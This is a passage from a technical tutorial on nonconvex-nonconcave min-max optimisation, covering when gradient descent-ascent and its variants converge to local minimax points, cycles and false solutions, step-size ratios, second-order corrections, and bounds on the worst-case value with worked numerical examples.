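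Mazumdar and colleagues consider convergence to any point that is not a local Nash equilibrium undesirable, because some player would want to deviate. That judgement suits simultaneous play but is too strict when the minimiser moves first, because it also excludes local minimax points like the one in Daskalakis and Panageas's example. A user can often distinguish such points from other non-Nash limits by checking f_yy at the limit, since a positive eigenvalue rules out a local minimax point.

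GDA can also fail to converge to a good solution. In Jin and colleagues' example, −x² + 2xy − y²/2, the origin is a strict local minimax point, but the eigenvalues there are 0.5 ± 1.32i, and their positive real part makes runs spiral away. Making the maximiser's steps larger than the minimiser's can make runs converge to the origin instead.

### What the limit theorems guarantee

Daskalakis and Panageas turned these observations into a theorem for smooth problems without constraints. Its positive half is that every strict local saddle point attracts GDA if η is small enough. In the proof, the blocks of H that describe the players' interaction, −f_xy and f_yx, have opposite signs and cancel out of the real parts of the eigenvalues. Each real part is then a weighted average of curvatures from −f_xx and f_yy, which are both negative definite at a strict local saddle point. The real parts are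 therefore negative, even if the interaction makes the run rotate.

The converse is false, since the examples include points that attract GDA but are not strict local saddle points.

The other half of the theorem concerns points that the stability test classifies as unstable. If f is L-smooth and η is below 1/L, the starting pairs from which GDA converges to such a point form a set of measure zero, so a start drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of leading there. Close to an unstable point, the pairs that stay nearby lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, like a line in a plane. Because η is below 1/L, the update is locally invertible, so tracing this surface back through earlier steps gives only sets of measure zero, and their union also has measure zero.

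Mazumdar and colleagues proved a similar avoidance result for any number of players, each with its own step size, and extended it to noisy gradients. Their result matters more when the players' interests are not exactly opposed, because GDA can then avoid even a Nash equilibrium from almost every starting point. This does not happen at strict local saddle points of a min-max problem.

These theorems restrict where a run can converge, but they do not guarantee that it will. On f = xy, GDA avoids the unstable origin, as the theorem requires, and diverges. Avoiding unstable points helps in plain minimisation because gradient descent can then settle only at a better stationary point, but in a min-max problem the run may never settle.

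### Cycles and recurrent orbits

As η shrinks, a GDA run follows the path of a differential equation more and more closely:

dx/dt = −f_x(x, y), dy/dt = f_y(x, y).

The solutions of this equation are called its flow. For f = xy, the flow moves in circles around the origin. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, showed that small changes to a bilinear function can turn such circles into a single loop that attracts runs from almost every starting point, although no point on the loop is stationary.

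The following function behaves in this way:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with a small ε > 0.

Its only stationary point is the origin, which is unstable because f_yy = ε is positive while f_xx is zero. Along the flow, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴), so the run moves outwards when |y| < 1 and inwards when |y| > 1. Averaged over a circle of radius r, the two effects balance when r² = 4/3. For small ε, every run that starts away from the origin ends up on a loop of radius about 1.15. The equation is a version of the Van der Pol oscillator, which Mazumdar and colleagues mention as a classic case of players converging to a cycle.

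Stopping at a point on the loop can be much worse than finding a solution. For this f, the worst-case value φ(x) is lowest at x = 0, where it equals ε/4, and it is at least |x| + ε/4 everywhere else. With ε = 0.1, the minimum is 0.025, but a user who stops the run when x is near 1.15 gets a worst-case value of at least 1.17.

A problem can also have a loop and an attracting solution at the same time. Consider

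f(x, y) = xy + ε(−y²/2 + 5y⁴/12 − y⁶/15).

The origin is now a local saddle point that attracts GDA for small enough steps. But for small ε, the flow has an unstable loop at radius 1 and an attracting loop at radius 2. A run that starts inside the unstable loop reaches the origin, and one that starts outside it circles forever at about radius 2. In examples from Hsieh and colleagues, an unstable loop also keeps outside runs from reaching the solution. If the gradients are noisy enough, such a loop is likely to repel runs from the solution.

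Runs can also fail to settle on problems that have no attracting loop. Hsieh and colleagues credit Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras with showing that the flow can be Poincaré recurrent, meaning that almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. In this construction, the payoff is bilinear in nonlinear functions of each player's variable, much as a network's loss depends on its weights only through its outputs.

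A small example is f(x, y) = sin(x) sin(y), which is neither convex in x nor concave in y. The product cos(x) cos(y) stays constant along its flow. Near the origin, which is a saddle point, the level curves of this product are closed loops, so each run stays on the loop where it started. An attracting loop, by contrast, draws in runs from many different starting points. GDA with a fixed η drifts outwards from these loops, as it does on xy.

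### What other updates repair

Several changes to the update remove the outward drift on f = xy. Because extragradient uses the gradients at a trial pair, it multiplies each part of the displacement by 1 + ηλ + η²λ² instead of 1 + ηλ, and for λ = i the extra term pulls the run inwards. Optimistic GDA gets a similar effect from one new gradient per step by reusing the previous one:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2η f_x(xₜ, yₜ) + η f_x(xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

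yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 2η f_y(xₜ, yₜ) − η f_y(xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

Alternating GDA prevents the growth but does not converge. It keeps x² − ηxy + y² constant, so the run stays on an ellipse.

| Update on f = xy, with η = 0.1 | Distance from the origin after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1.64 |
| Alternating GDA | Between 0.95 and 1.06 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic GDA | 0.61 |

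Momentum, which adds a multiple β of the previous movement to each step, speeds up many minimisation methods. With simultaneous updates on xy, it fails for every positive β, and negative momentum also diverges. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026) proved in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* that a negative β works if the players alternate their updates. With β = −1/2 and η = 1/(5L), the average squared length of the gradient over T steps is at most 12D²/(η²T) for every smooth convex-concave f with a saddle point, where D is the starting distance from that point. If L = D = 1, the average is at most 0.01 after 30,000 steps.

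Extragradient and optimistic GDA converge on xy, but on nonconvex problems they can also stabilise false solutions. On 3x² + 5xy + y² with η = 0.1, extragradient approaches the false solution faster than GDA does, with a multiplier of size 0.77 instead of 0.85. Daskalakis and Panageas proved that if η is below 1/(2L), every stationary point that is stable for GDA is also stable for optimistic GDA, and that some points are stable only for optimistic GDA. One of their examples is x²/2 + 4xy + y²/2, where y minimises f at the stationary point instead of maximising it. GDA spirals away from this false solution, but optimistic GDA converges to it.

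The next table compares the updates near the origin, for small and equal step sizes.

| Function | Eigenvalues of H | What the origin is | GDA | Extragradient and optimistic GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + 3xy − y² | −2 ± 3i | Saddle point | Converges | Converge |
| xy | ±i | Saddle point | Spirals out | Converge |
| −x² + 5xy − y² | ±4.58i | Local minimax point | Spirals out | Converge |
| −x² + 2xy − y²/2 | 0.5 ± 1.32i | Local minimax point | Spirals out | Spiral out |
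| 3x² + 5xy + y² | −2 ± 3i | Solution only if the maximiser moves first | Converges | Converge |
| x²/2 + 4xy + y²/2 | ±3.87i | Solution only if the maximiser moves first | Spirals out | Converge |

Zhang and colleagues found that extragradient and optimistic GDA always converge locally to non-degenerate local saddle points, but that reaching local minimax points in general requires two different step sizes.

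Optimistic GDA can converge to more points than GDA, and this can still help when the target is a saddle point. Daskalakis and Panageas planted a local saddle point in a random polynomial with five variables per player and ran both methods from 10,000 random starts. GDA reached the planted point from 79.3% of the starts, and optimistic GDA reached it from 87%.

Attracting loops are harder to fix. Hsieh and colleagues analysed a large family of methods, including extragradient, optimistic and alternating updates, with noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink to zero. The trial pair in extragradient is a distance of order η from the current pair, so its gradients differ from the current ones by order η. As the steps shrink, this correction vanishes and every method in the family follows the same flow. On xy, the flow circles the origin at a constant distance, so even a tiny correction determines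 whether runs move towards the origin or away from it. But when the flow itself pulls runs onto a loop, a vanishing correction cannot move them off it. Hsieh and colleagues therefore warn that bilinear games may be a poor testbed for methods meant to train GANs.

With a fixed step size, extragradient can escape a weak cycle but converge to a false solution. On f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4) with ε = 0.1, a step size of η = 0.2 makes the origin attracting, so the run converges there instead of cycling. The origin is a stationary point but not a local minimax point, because the maximiser is at a local minimum of f in y.

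### A topological limit on convergence guarantees

A user might still hope for a better update rule that comes with a guarantee for every start. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, proved that one natural form of this guarantee is impossible, even for a quadratic f with independent constraints. In their example, each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. With x as the minimiser's choice and y as the maximiser's, the function is

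f(x, y) = y₁y₂ − y₁y₃ + y₂y₃ − y₂ + ½‖x − y‖².

The last term makes the minimiser match the maximiser, so x = y at every first-order stationary point. The shared position can be the centre of the cube or any point on a closed loop of six of the cube's edges.

Suppose that a continuous update rule left every stationary point in place and brought every starting point close to the stationary set within some fixed number of steps. Because the set of allowed pairs has no holes, it contains a surface that spans the loop, like a soap film on a wire. After enough steps, the rule would move the whole surface into a thin tube around the loop without tearing it or moving its edge. But no surface inside the tube can span the loop, because the tube has a hole through the middle, so no such rule exists.

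The result covers projected GDA, extragradient, optimistic updates and momentum, and it holds however much computing power is available. It also rules out any continuous measure of progress that is zero exactly at the stationary points and falls at every step elsewhere. Soleymani and colleagues showed that the obstacle remains for nearby quadratic functions and for approximate stationary points with a small enough tolerance.

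The theorem does not imply that typical runs on the example cycle or diverge. A rule might still reach a stationary point from every starting point, but with no common limit on how long this takes, or with some runs that start near the stationary set moving far away first. The theorem does not cover randomised or discontinuous methods, or methods that aim for one selected stationary point instead of the whole set.

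## Changing the updates so that only local minimax points attract them

GDA with equal step sizes treats the two players alike, so it can converge to a point that isn't local minimax and spiral away from one that is. An update can account for the order of play by letting the maximiser move faster, or by using second derivatives to predict the maximiser's reply.

### A faster maximiser

With a large step-size ratio γ, y gets close to its best reply before x has moved far, so the minimiser's gradient, f_x, is close to its value at that reply. For −x² + 5xy − y², f_x = −2x + 5y. If y is still at 0, f_x is −2x, and descent pushes x away from the solution at 0. Once y has reached its best reply, 2.5x, f_x is 10.5x, and descent moves x back towards 0.

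Jin and colleagues extend the stability test to other ratios by dividing the top row of H, the matrix used at γ = 1, by γ. For small steps, a stationary point again attracts GDA if every eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, J_γ, has a negative real part. When each player has one variable, this happens exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive:

f_yy − f_xx/γ < 0 and (f_xy² − f_xx f_yy)/γ > 0.

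Changing the ratio γ can change the sign of the trace, but not the sign of the determinant. For −x² + 5xy − y², the trace is 2/γ − 2 and the determinant is 21/γ, so the origin attracts GDA once γ exceeds 1. For 3x² + 5xy + y², whose origin is a false solution, the trace is 2 − 6/γ and the determinant is 13/γ, so the origin stops attracting GDA once γ exceeds 3.

As γ grows, the first condition becomes f_yy < 0. Dividing the second by −f_yy then gives f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy > 0. Together, these two inequalities are the second-order test for a strict local minimax point.

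| Function | What the origin is | Ratios at which it attracts GDA |
|---|---|---|
| −x² + 5xy − y² | Local minimax point | γ > 1 |
| −x² + 2xy − y²/2 | Local minimax point | γ > 2 |
| −100x² + 20xy − y²/2 | Local minimax point | γ > 200 |
| 3x² + 5xy + y² | Solution only if the maximiser moves first | γ < 3 |
| xy | Saddle point | None |
| x²/2 + xy + y⁴ | Local solution only if the maximiser moves first | All |

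Replacing x by x/10 in the third function gives the second, so the two describe the same problem in different units. The required ratio therefore depends on how the user scales the variables, and a value that worked on one problem is a poor guide to the next.

A large γ also slows convergence, because the minimiser's steps shrink in proportion. On −x² + 5xy − y² with η = 0.5, halving the distance to the origin takes about 3 steps with γ = 10, 12 with γ = 100 and 131 with γ = 1,000.

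### How large the ratio must be

When each player has several variables, let S = f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx, the curvature that the minimiser faces after the maximiser's reply. If f_yy is invertible, then as γ grows, one group of eigenvalues of J_γ approaches the eigenvalues of f_yy and the rest approach those of −S/γ. These limiting values are all negative if f_yy is negative definite and S is positive definite.

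Jin and colleagues proved a version of this for γ tending to infinity. Every strict local minimax point attracts GDA in the small-step limit for all large enough γ. Conversely, a point that attracts GDA at arbitrarily large γ is either a strict local minimax point or a stationary point where f_yy is singular. They also proved that no single γ works for every function.

The theorem does not specify how large γ must be at a given point. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, found the exact threshold for strict local minimax points. A stationary point where f_yy and S are invertible is a strict local minimax point if and only if there is a finite γ* such that the point attracts GDA for every γ > γ*. They also calculated a finite ratio above which a false solution that attracts GDA at γ = 1 is always unstable. This again requires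 f_yy to be invertible, as x²/2 + xy + y⁴ shows.

One of their examples is the game that Jin and colleagues built by combining two separate games. The origin is not a solution of this game for either order of play, but it attracts GDA at γ = 1. At γ = 2 it no longer does.

Fiez and Ratliff give a formula for γ* as the largest positive real eigenvalue of a certain matrix, or zero if there is none. The formula requires the second derivatives at the solution, which the user does not know in advance. The matrix also has one row for every pairing of one player's variable with the other's, so it has a million rows when each player has a thousand variables. In practice, the user has to find a good ratio by trial and error.

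Making the ratio grow without limit during the run does not safely avoid this problem. Fiez and Ratliff warn that the faster player then converges too quickly and progress stalls. In a GAN, for instance, the discriminator may stop giving the generator enough information to improve.

A large γ also does not rule out cycles. At γ = 1, runs on the function xy + 0.1(y²/2 − y⁴/4) end on a loop of radius about 1.15. The function has no local minimax point, so GDA cannot converge to one at any γ. At very large γ, y stays near a local maximum while x drifts, until that maximum disappears and y jumps to another. The run still cycles, but x stays within about 0.04 of its best value, 0. The worst-case value φ(x) is therefore at most about 0.07, compared with 1.17 or more when x is near 1.15.

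### Correcting the step with second derivatives

Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, proposed a method that does not need a slow minimiser. For each x near a solution, there is a nearby y at which f_y = 0, and these pairs form a ridge in the graph of f. When x moves along the ridge, y should move by −f_yy⁻¹ f_yx times as much. GDA leaves y behind, so every step of the minimiser takes the pair off the ridge. Their method, follow-the-ridge, adds the missing movement:

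xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η_x f_x

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η_y f_y + η_x f_yy⁻¹ f_yx f_x

Here η_x and η_y are the players' step sizes, and all derivatives are taken at the current pair. For −x² + 5xy − y², the ridge is y = 2.5x. From (1, 2.5) with both step sizes at 0.05, the minimiser moves x to 0.475. GDA would leave y at 2.5, but the correction moves it to 2.5 × 0.475 = 1.1875, so the new pair is still on the ridge.

Near a stationary point, the eigenvalues of the update are those of I + η_y f_yy and I − η_x S, so small steps shrink every displacement from a strict local minimax point. On 3x² + 5xy + y², the first matrix is 1 + 2η_y, which exceeds 1, so the run leaves the false solution. Wang and colleagues proved that if f_yy is invertible and the step sizes are suitable, every strictly stable point is a local minimax point and every local minimax point is at least weakly stable.

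All these eigenvalues are real, so runs do not rotate around the solution and ordinary positive momentum works. Let κ be the largest curvature of f at the solution divided by the smallest eigenvalue of −f_yy. S. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of steps is proportional to κ² without momentum and to κ with it.

Other second-order methods change the minimiser's step instead. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff had earlier proposed that the minimiser follow f_x − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_y, the slope it would face if the maximiser responded immediately. On −x² + 5xy − y², this equals 10.5x for every y. But using second derivatives does not guarantee that a method avoids false solutions. Consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment, which are designed to suppress rotation, both converged to the false solution at the origin when Wang and colleagues tested them on 3x² + 4xy + y².

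The extra cost comes from f_yy⁻¹, which is too large to compute for a neural network. Wang and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method, which solves a linear system using only products of the matrix with vectors. Two gradient evaluations give such a Hessian-vector product approximately, without forming the Hessian:

(∇f(z + hv) − ∇f(z − hv)) / 2h, for a small h, where z = (x, y).

Multiplying both sides of the system by f_yy makes it suitable for conjugate gradients, but each iteration then needs two Hessian-vector products. Ten iterations and the setup need 22 products, or about 44 extra gradient evaluations per step. Conjugate gradients needs more iterations when f_yy is nearly singular, and squaring f_yy increases the number further.

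On a small GAN trained on three clusters of data, Wang and colleagues' method found all three clusters and its gradient shrank towards zero, while GDA missed part of the data and did not converge. On images of the digits 0 and 1, the gradient fell faster than under GDA but did not vanish, and the generated images were barely better. *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) proposes the same update for training a quantum generative model and gives formulas for the model's second derivatives.

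### When f_yy is singular

Making the maximiser faster can fail in two ways when f_yy is singular. GDA may avoid a genuine solution, as it does on xy, where the eigenvalues of J_γ are ±i/√γ and runs spiral away from the origin at every ratio. It may also converge to a point that is not a solution, such as the origin of x²/2 + xy + y⁴, where f(0, y) = y⁴ and y = 0 is therefore the maximiser's worst choice.

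Chae and colleagues traced the first problem to directions of y in which f has no curvature but interacts with x. Each such direction gives J_γ a pair of eigenvalues close to ±iσ/√γ, where σ measures the strength of the interaction. GDA runs move outwards in the corresponding directions unless the pair's small real part is negative enough.

The proposed remedy is two-timescale extragradient, which uses the ratio γ in both the trial and actual steps. On xy, each update multiplies the displacement's component along each eigenvector by a number with squared modulus 1 − η²/γ + η⁴/γ², so runs converge if η² < γ.

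The step size η can also be too small for this method. For −x² + 2xy, the concavity in x pushes runs away from the solution by an amount proportional to η, while the extragradient correction pulls them back by an amount proportional to η². At large γ, the correction outweighs the push only if η > 1/2. Chae and colleagues' theorem covers only η < 1/L, which is about 0.31 here, so it does not apply to this solution. For −0.1x² + 2xy, η only has to exceed 0.05, and 1/L is about 0.48, so there is a wide range of usable step sizes.

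In general, they proved that points satisfying their second-order conditions attract the method at large γ, for some range of η just below 1/L, if the full Hessian is invertible and the outward push is weak enough relative to L. Almost no starting point leads to a stationary point that violates the conditions if η is below about 0.62/L and either f_yy or their restricted version of S is invertible at that point. But a point can satisfy the conditions without being a solution, as the origin does for x²/2 + xy + y⁴.

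Because of this gap, Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) put forward the question in their paper's title, *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?*, as an open problem. A first-order method uses only values and gradients of f. Chae, Kim and Kim also questioned whether local minimax points are the right target. If y must lie between −1 and 1, the origin is a local minimax point of −x² + 2xy, but the minimiser can do better by choosing x > 2, where the function is negative for every allowed y. They suggested an alternative definition that excludes the origin by allowing the maximiser to reply only in directions where f_yy is not zero.

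### An algorithm that compares function values

Hu and Simchi-Levi partially answered this open problem by adding an auxiliary variable, a random comparison and restarts to GDA.

The auxiliary variable v has the same dimension as y and follows it slowly. With η = 1/(4L), each iteration first computes

x′ = x − (η/γ) f_x

ỹ = y + η(f_y − s(y − v))

v′ = v + (ηs/γ)(y − v)

While v is nearly fixed, the maximiser performs gradient ascent on f(x, y) − (s/2)‖y − v‖². The quadratic term adds downward curvature in directions where f has none. When the iterates converge, v equals y and the quadratic term's gradient is zero, so the stationary points do not change.

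On f = xy, for example, y quickly reaches v + x/s. In units of η/γ per step, x then changes by −x/s − v and v changes by x. Without the term −x/s, x and v would circle forever, but with it they spiral in. On −x² + 2xy, the same calculation gives convergence for any s below 2, so the method can reach the solution that the extragradient theorem did not cover.

The comparison deals with false solutions. The algorithm draws a random point ŷ within a distance ℓ of ỹ and replaces ỹ with it only if f(x′, ŷ) exceeds f(x′, ỹ) by more than the margin

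ℓ √(Lℓ(‖∇f(x, y)‖ + s‖y − v‖)).

The margin tends to zero as a run settles. If y is not a local maximum at the limit, some nearby replies give a fixed gain, and the algorithm will eventually draw one whose gain exceeds the margin. Near a solution, with ℓ small enough, any gain shrinks at least in proportion to the distance from the solution, while the margin shrinks only like the square root of that distance, so the algorithm rejects every draw once it is close enough. On the function xy, Hu and Simchi-Levi's method accepted no draws in 2,000 iterations and approached the solution. With the margin set to zero, it accepted about half of the draws and never settled.

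The right values of s, γ and ℓ depend on the unknown solution, so the algorithm tries a series of scales c = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with s = Lc, γ = 1/c² and ℓ = c. In each trial, the n-th step may move (x, y, v) by at most α²(1 − α)ⁿ, where α is at most 1/2 and depends on the gradient at the start of the trial. These limits sum to α, so a trial whose steps all stay within them must converge. If a step exceeds its limit, the algorithm starts another trial nearby, with a small random shift and a smaller c. After a set number of failures, it draws new starting points from a normal distribution centred on the original one, and draws c at random too.

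The local theorem assumes that

- f has no constraints and is twice continuously differentiable everywhere;
- the user knows a bound L on the size of the Hessian that holds everywhere;
- the target is a calm local minimax point, and the full Hessian there is invertible, although f_yy may be singular;
- the run starts close enough to the target.

The algorithm then reaches the target after finitely many restarts, whatever the random draws, and the error bound in the last trial shrinks geometrically. Instead of the last two assumptions, the global theorem requires that the full Hessian is invertible at every stationary point, that at least one calm local minimax point exists, and that the starting point is not stationary. The whole run then converges to some calm local minimax point with probability one.

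The problem remains open for points that are not calm and for points where the full Hessian is singular. The singular case matters for neural networks because over-parameterised networks often have continuous families of equivalent solutions.

Hu and Simchi-Levi also tested the method on two problems with false solutions, one with two variables and one with four. Every run started close to a false solution. Their method left it and approached a true solution, while two extragradient methods did not reach one in 300,000 iterations. Without the comparison, their method also converged to the false solution. These tests used fixed parameters and no restarts, so they support the update and the comparison but not the global search.

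### Convergence without a rate

A later section describes proofs that, on some functions, any algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension even to find a first-order stationary point. Convergence with probability one is consistent with this, because it means only that the run eventually succeeds. The geometric rate applies only to the last trial, and the theorem does not bound the number of trials before it.

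The restarts can take a long time, because if local trials fail, the algorithm has to draw a start in the right neighbourhood by chance. With ten variables per player, (x, y, v) has 30 coordinates. The chance that one draw from the normal distribution lands within 0.5 of a given point is then below 1 in 10²⁵, and falls exponentially as the dimension grows. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave bounds on the total number of queries to future work.

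Results that give a convergence rate need further assumptions or a weaker target. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how to reach a stationary point to within ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The result assumes a compactness condition and a regularity condition. In unconstrained problems, the regularity condition holds if f_yy stays uniformly invertible near stationary points. But y need not even be a local maximum at the point found.

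### Choosing γ and checking a limit

The following procedure is for smooth problems. If the variables have upper and lower bounds, it applies to the coordinates that are not held at a bound by a nonzero gradient. If the gradients are noisy, every check should use the same large sample of data.

1. Start with a moderate ratio, such as γ = 10. From time to time, freeze x, take a hundred extra ascent steps in y, and compare f_x before and after. If the two gradients point in clearly different directions, y is lagging behind, so raise γ.
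2. When the gradient is close to zero, shift the pair slightly at random and continue with γ four times as large. If the run leaves, and still leaves at larger ratios and smaller steps, reject the point.
3. Estimate the largest eigenvalue of f_yy with the Lanczos method, which needs only Hessian-vector products. If it is clearly positive, reject the point. If it is close to zero, go to step 5.
4. If it is clearly negative, estimate the smallest eigenvalue of S. To multiply S by a vector u, solve f_yy w = f_yx u by conjugate gradients and compute f_xx u − f_xy w. A clearly positive result indicates a strict local minimax point, and a clearly negative one rules the point out.
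5. If f_yy is nearly singular, compare f(x, y) with its values at many random replies near y. A gain larger than the numerical error shows that y is not a local maximum. Finding no gain leaves the point undecided.

With 20 conjugate gradient iterations per solve and 50 Lanczos steps, step 4 takes about 1,100 Hessian-vector products, or 2,200 gradient evaluations. This is practical even for a large network, although a badly conditioned f_yy needs more iterations.

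The eigenvalue test is more reliable when it rejects a point than when it accepts one. A single direction v with v·f_yy v > 0 proves that y is not a local maximum, but the Lanczos method can miss such a direction. Wang and colleagues applied the test to their small GAN and found no positive eigenvalues of f_yy and no negative eigenvalues of S. That result is consistent with a local minimax point, but it proves that the point is one only if none of the eigenvalues is zero.

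## Checking whether a local solution is a global one

Even a strict local minimax point can have a worst-case value φ(x) far above the lowest possible. This can happen because x is at or near a local minimum of φ that is not global, because y is at a local maximum that is not global, or because the x that minimizes φ belongs to a pair that is not stationary, so gradient methods do not stop there.

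### Three sources of the gap

A wrong valley is familiar from ordinary minimisation. Consider

f(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x − y².

For every x, f is largest at y = 0, so φ(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x. This function has local minima near x = −1.04, where φ is about −0.31, and near x = 0.96, where φ is about 0.29. With small steps, GDA ends at the worse minimum whenever it starts with x above 0.08. The pair it finds there is a strict local saddle point and passes every second-order test. Maximizing better over y would not reveal the problem either, because f already equals φ at that pair. To find the better minimum, the user has to restart from other values of x.

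In the next example, the opponent is stuck. Let

f(x, y) = x² + xy + y² − y, with y between −1 and 1.

The point (−1/2, 1) is a local saddle point, where f is −0.25. The minimiser has no better choice of x against y = 1. The slope of f in y is 0.5 and y is already at its upper limit, so no small change in y helps the maximiser. But changing y to −1 raises f to 2.75, so the value at the local saddle point understates φ(−1/2) by 3. The choice of x is also wrong, because the minimiser chose it against y = 1, which is not the maximiser's best reply. The best choice is x = 1/2, which keeps f at or below 1.75 for every y.

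The third source has no counterpart in smooth, unconstrained minimisation, where every global minimum is stationary. Jin and colleagues illustrate it with the two-peaked function discussed earlier, 0.2xy − cos(y), for x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The global minimax points are (0, −π) and (0, π), where f is 1. The slope f_x is 0.2π, or about 0.63, at (0, π) and about −0.63 at (0, −π), so GDA immediately lowers x from the first point and raises it from the second. Any change in x raises one of the two peaks, so φ has a kink at x = 0, although f is smooth.

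From near (0, π), GDA moves to about (−1, 2.94), and f falls from about 1 to 0.39. But the opponent can then raise f to 1.65 by switching to the other peak. The only local minimax points of this problem are (−1, 2.94) and its mirror image (1, −2.94), and φ takes its highest value at both. Restarting GDA and keeping the best local minimax point would therefore never find x = 0.

### A worked example: (x − y)² on the unit square

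For any x in this problem, φ(x) is the larger of x² and (1 − x)². As the opening section showed, the best x is 1/2, which guarantees a value of at most 1/4.

The slopes are f_x = 2(x − y) and f_y = −2(x − y), so the stationary points are the pairs with x = y, where f is 0. At any other pair, the minimiser can lower f by moving x towards y.

Suppose projected GDA starts from (0.6, 0.4) with step size η = 0.1 for both variables. Each step subtracts 0.2(x − y) from both coordinates, so x − y stays at 0.2 and both coordinates fall by 0.04 per step. After ten steps the pair is (0.2, 0). Projection then holds y at 0, and each further step multiplies x by 0.8, so the run converges to (0, 0).

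| Step | x | y | f(x, y) | φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The run passes close to the best x after three steps, but you can't tell this from the values of f. At the limit, φ is 1, its worst possible value, even though f and the gradient are both zero there. Every starting point with x > y leads to (0, 0), and every starting point with x < y leads to (1, 1), where φ is also 1.

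The limit is only marginally stable. If y rises from 0 to 0.01 while x stays at 0, both coordinates then increase by 0.002 per step, and the pair is close to (1, 1) after about 500 steps. If both coordinates rise to 0.01, the pair stays there. A curvature check also shows that the limit is not a solution, since f_yy = 2 is positive, and y = 0 is the maximiser's worst reply to x = 0.

Replacing the maximiser's small steps with a global search fixes the method. The best reply to x = 0.6 is y = 0, which gives a slope of 1.2 and moves x to 0.48. The best reply is then y = 1, which gives a slope of −1.04 and moves x back to 0.584. After that, x stays near 1/2, and it converges to 1/2 if the steps shrink suitably. The global search is easy here because it only has to compare two replies.

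### Bounding the worst-case value

For a fixed x, the value f(x, y) at any y is a lower bound on φ(x), and the usual way to improve the bound is to restart the inner maximisation from many points. In the example with f = x² + xy + y² − y, ascent at x = −1/2 reaches the global maximum at y = −1 from any start below 0.75, so a start drawn uniformly from the allowed range finds it with probability 7/8. If only a small fraction p of starts lead to the global maximum, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3/p restarts. That is about three million when p is one in a million, and the user does not normally know p.

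The search should not start only from the current y. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) points out that the current point is an attractor for gradient searches of this kind. In the unit-square problem at (0, 0), ascent from y = 0 never moves and gives an estimate of 0 for φ(0), while ascent from y = 0.01 reaches y = 1 and gives the correct value, 1. The paper also discusses picking the worst opponent from versions saved during training, which avoids the search but works only if a strong enough opponent is among them.

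An upper bound on φ(x) must hold for every allowed y, so it needs a certificate, which a grid of y values can provide. If f changes by at most G·r when y moves a distance r, and every allowed y is within r of a grid point, then φ(x) is at most the largest value of f on the grid plus G·r. For G = 1 and y in a unit cube, keeping the error within 0.1 takes 64 evaluations when y has two variables and about 10¹² when it has ten.

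Polynomials allow a more economical kind of certificate. For the unit-square problem at x = 1/2,

1/4 − (1/2 − y)² = y(1 − y).

The right-hand side is never negative for y between 0 and 1, so φ(1/2) ≤ 1/4, and anyone can check the proof by multiplying out. The Moment-SOS hierarchy searches for such identities, in which sums of squares multiply the constraints. According to *Polynomial Optimization, Certificates of Positivity, and Christoffel Function* (2023), it solves increasingly large convex problems whose bounds converge to the global optimum. Applied to −f(x, y) as a function of y, it gives upper bounds that decrease towards φ(x). At level t it uses a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree up to t. With 100 variables, the matrix has 5,151 rows at level 2 and 176,851 at level 3, so the method suits small problems or ones with special structure.

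### What the duality gap can show

To judge x, the user needs to know both φ(x) and how low φ could go. The duality gap from the convex-concave case, φ(x) − ψ(y), still helps here, where ψ(y) is again the minimum of f over x. A small gap proves that x is nearly optimal. A large gap proves only that the pair (x, y) is not close to a saddle point.

The next table compares the gap with the true excess (φ(x) minus the lowest possible φ) at the local solutions or limits found in the examples.

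| Function | Pair | f | φ(x) | True excess | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x² − 1)² + 0.3x − y² | (0.96, 0) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| x² + xy + y² − y | (−1/2, 1) | −0.25 | 2.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2xy − cos(y) | (−1, 2.94) | 0.39 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 1.26 |
| (x − y)² | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

In the last problem, ψ(y) is 0 for every y, so the gap is at least 1/4 at every pair, even those with x = 1/2. This gap is not a valid reason to reject x = 1/2 when the user's opponent moves second.

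Incomplete searches for φ and ψ also make the gap look smaller than it is. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) proposes estimating the gap by training a separate worst-case opponent for each player. It recommends using different data to train the pair, find the opponents and measure the gap, because an opponent fitted to one sample can look stronger on that sample than on new data. It also reports the estimate of φ(x) separately, which is the relevant number when the minimiser moves first.

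When f is convex in x, using several replies at once gives a better lower bound than ψ. For any list of replies y₁, …, y_k,

min over x of max over i of f(x, y_i) ≤ min over x of φ(x),

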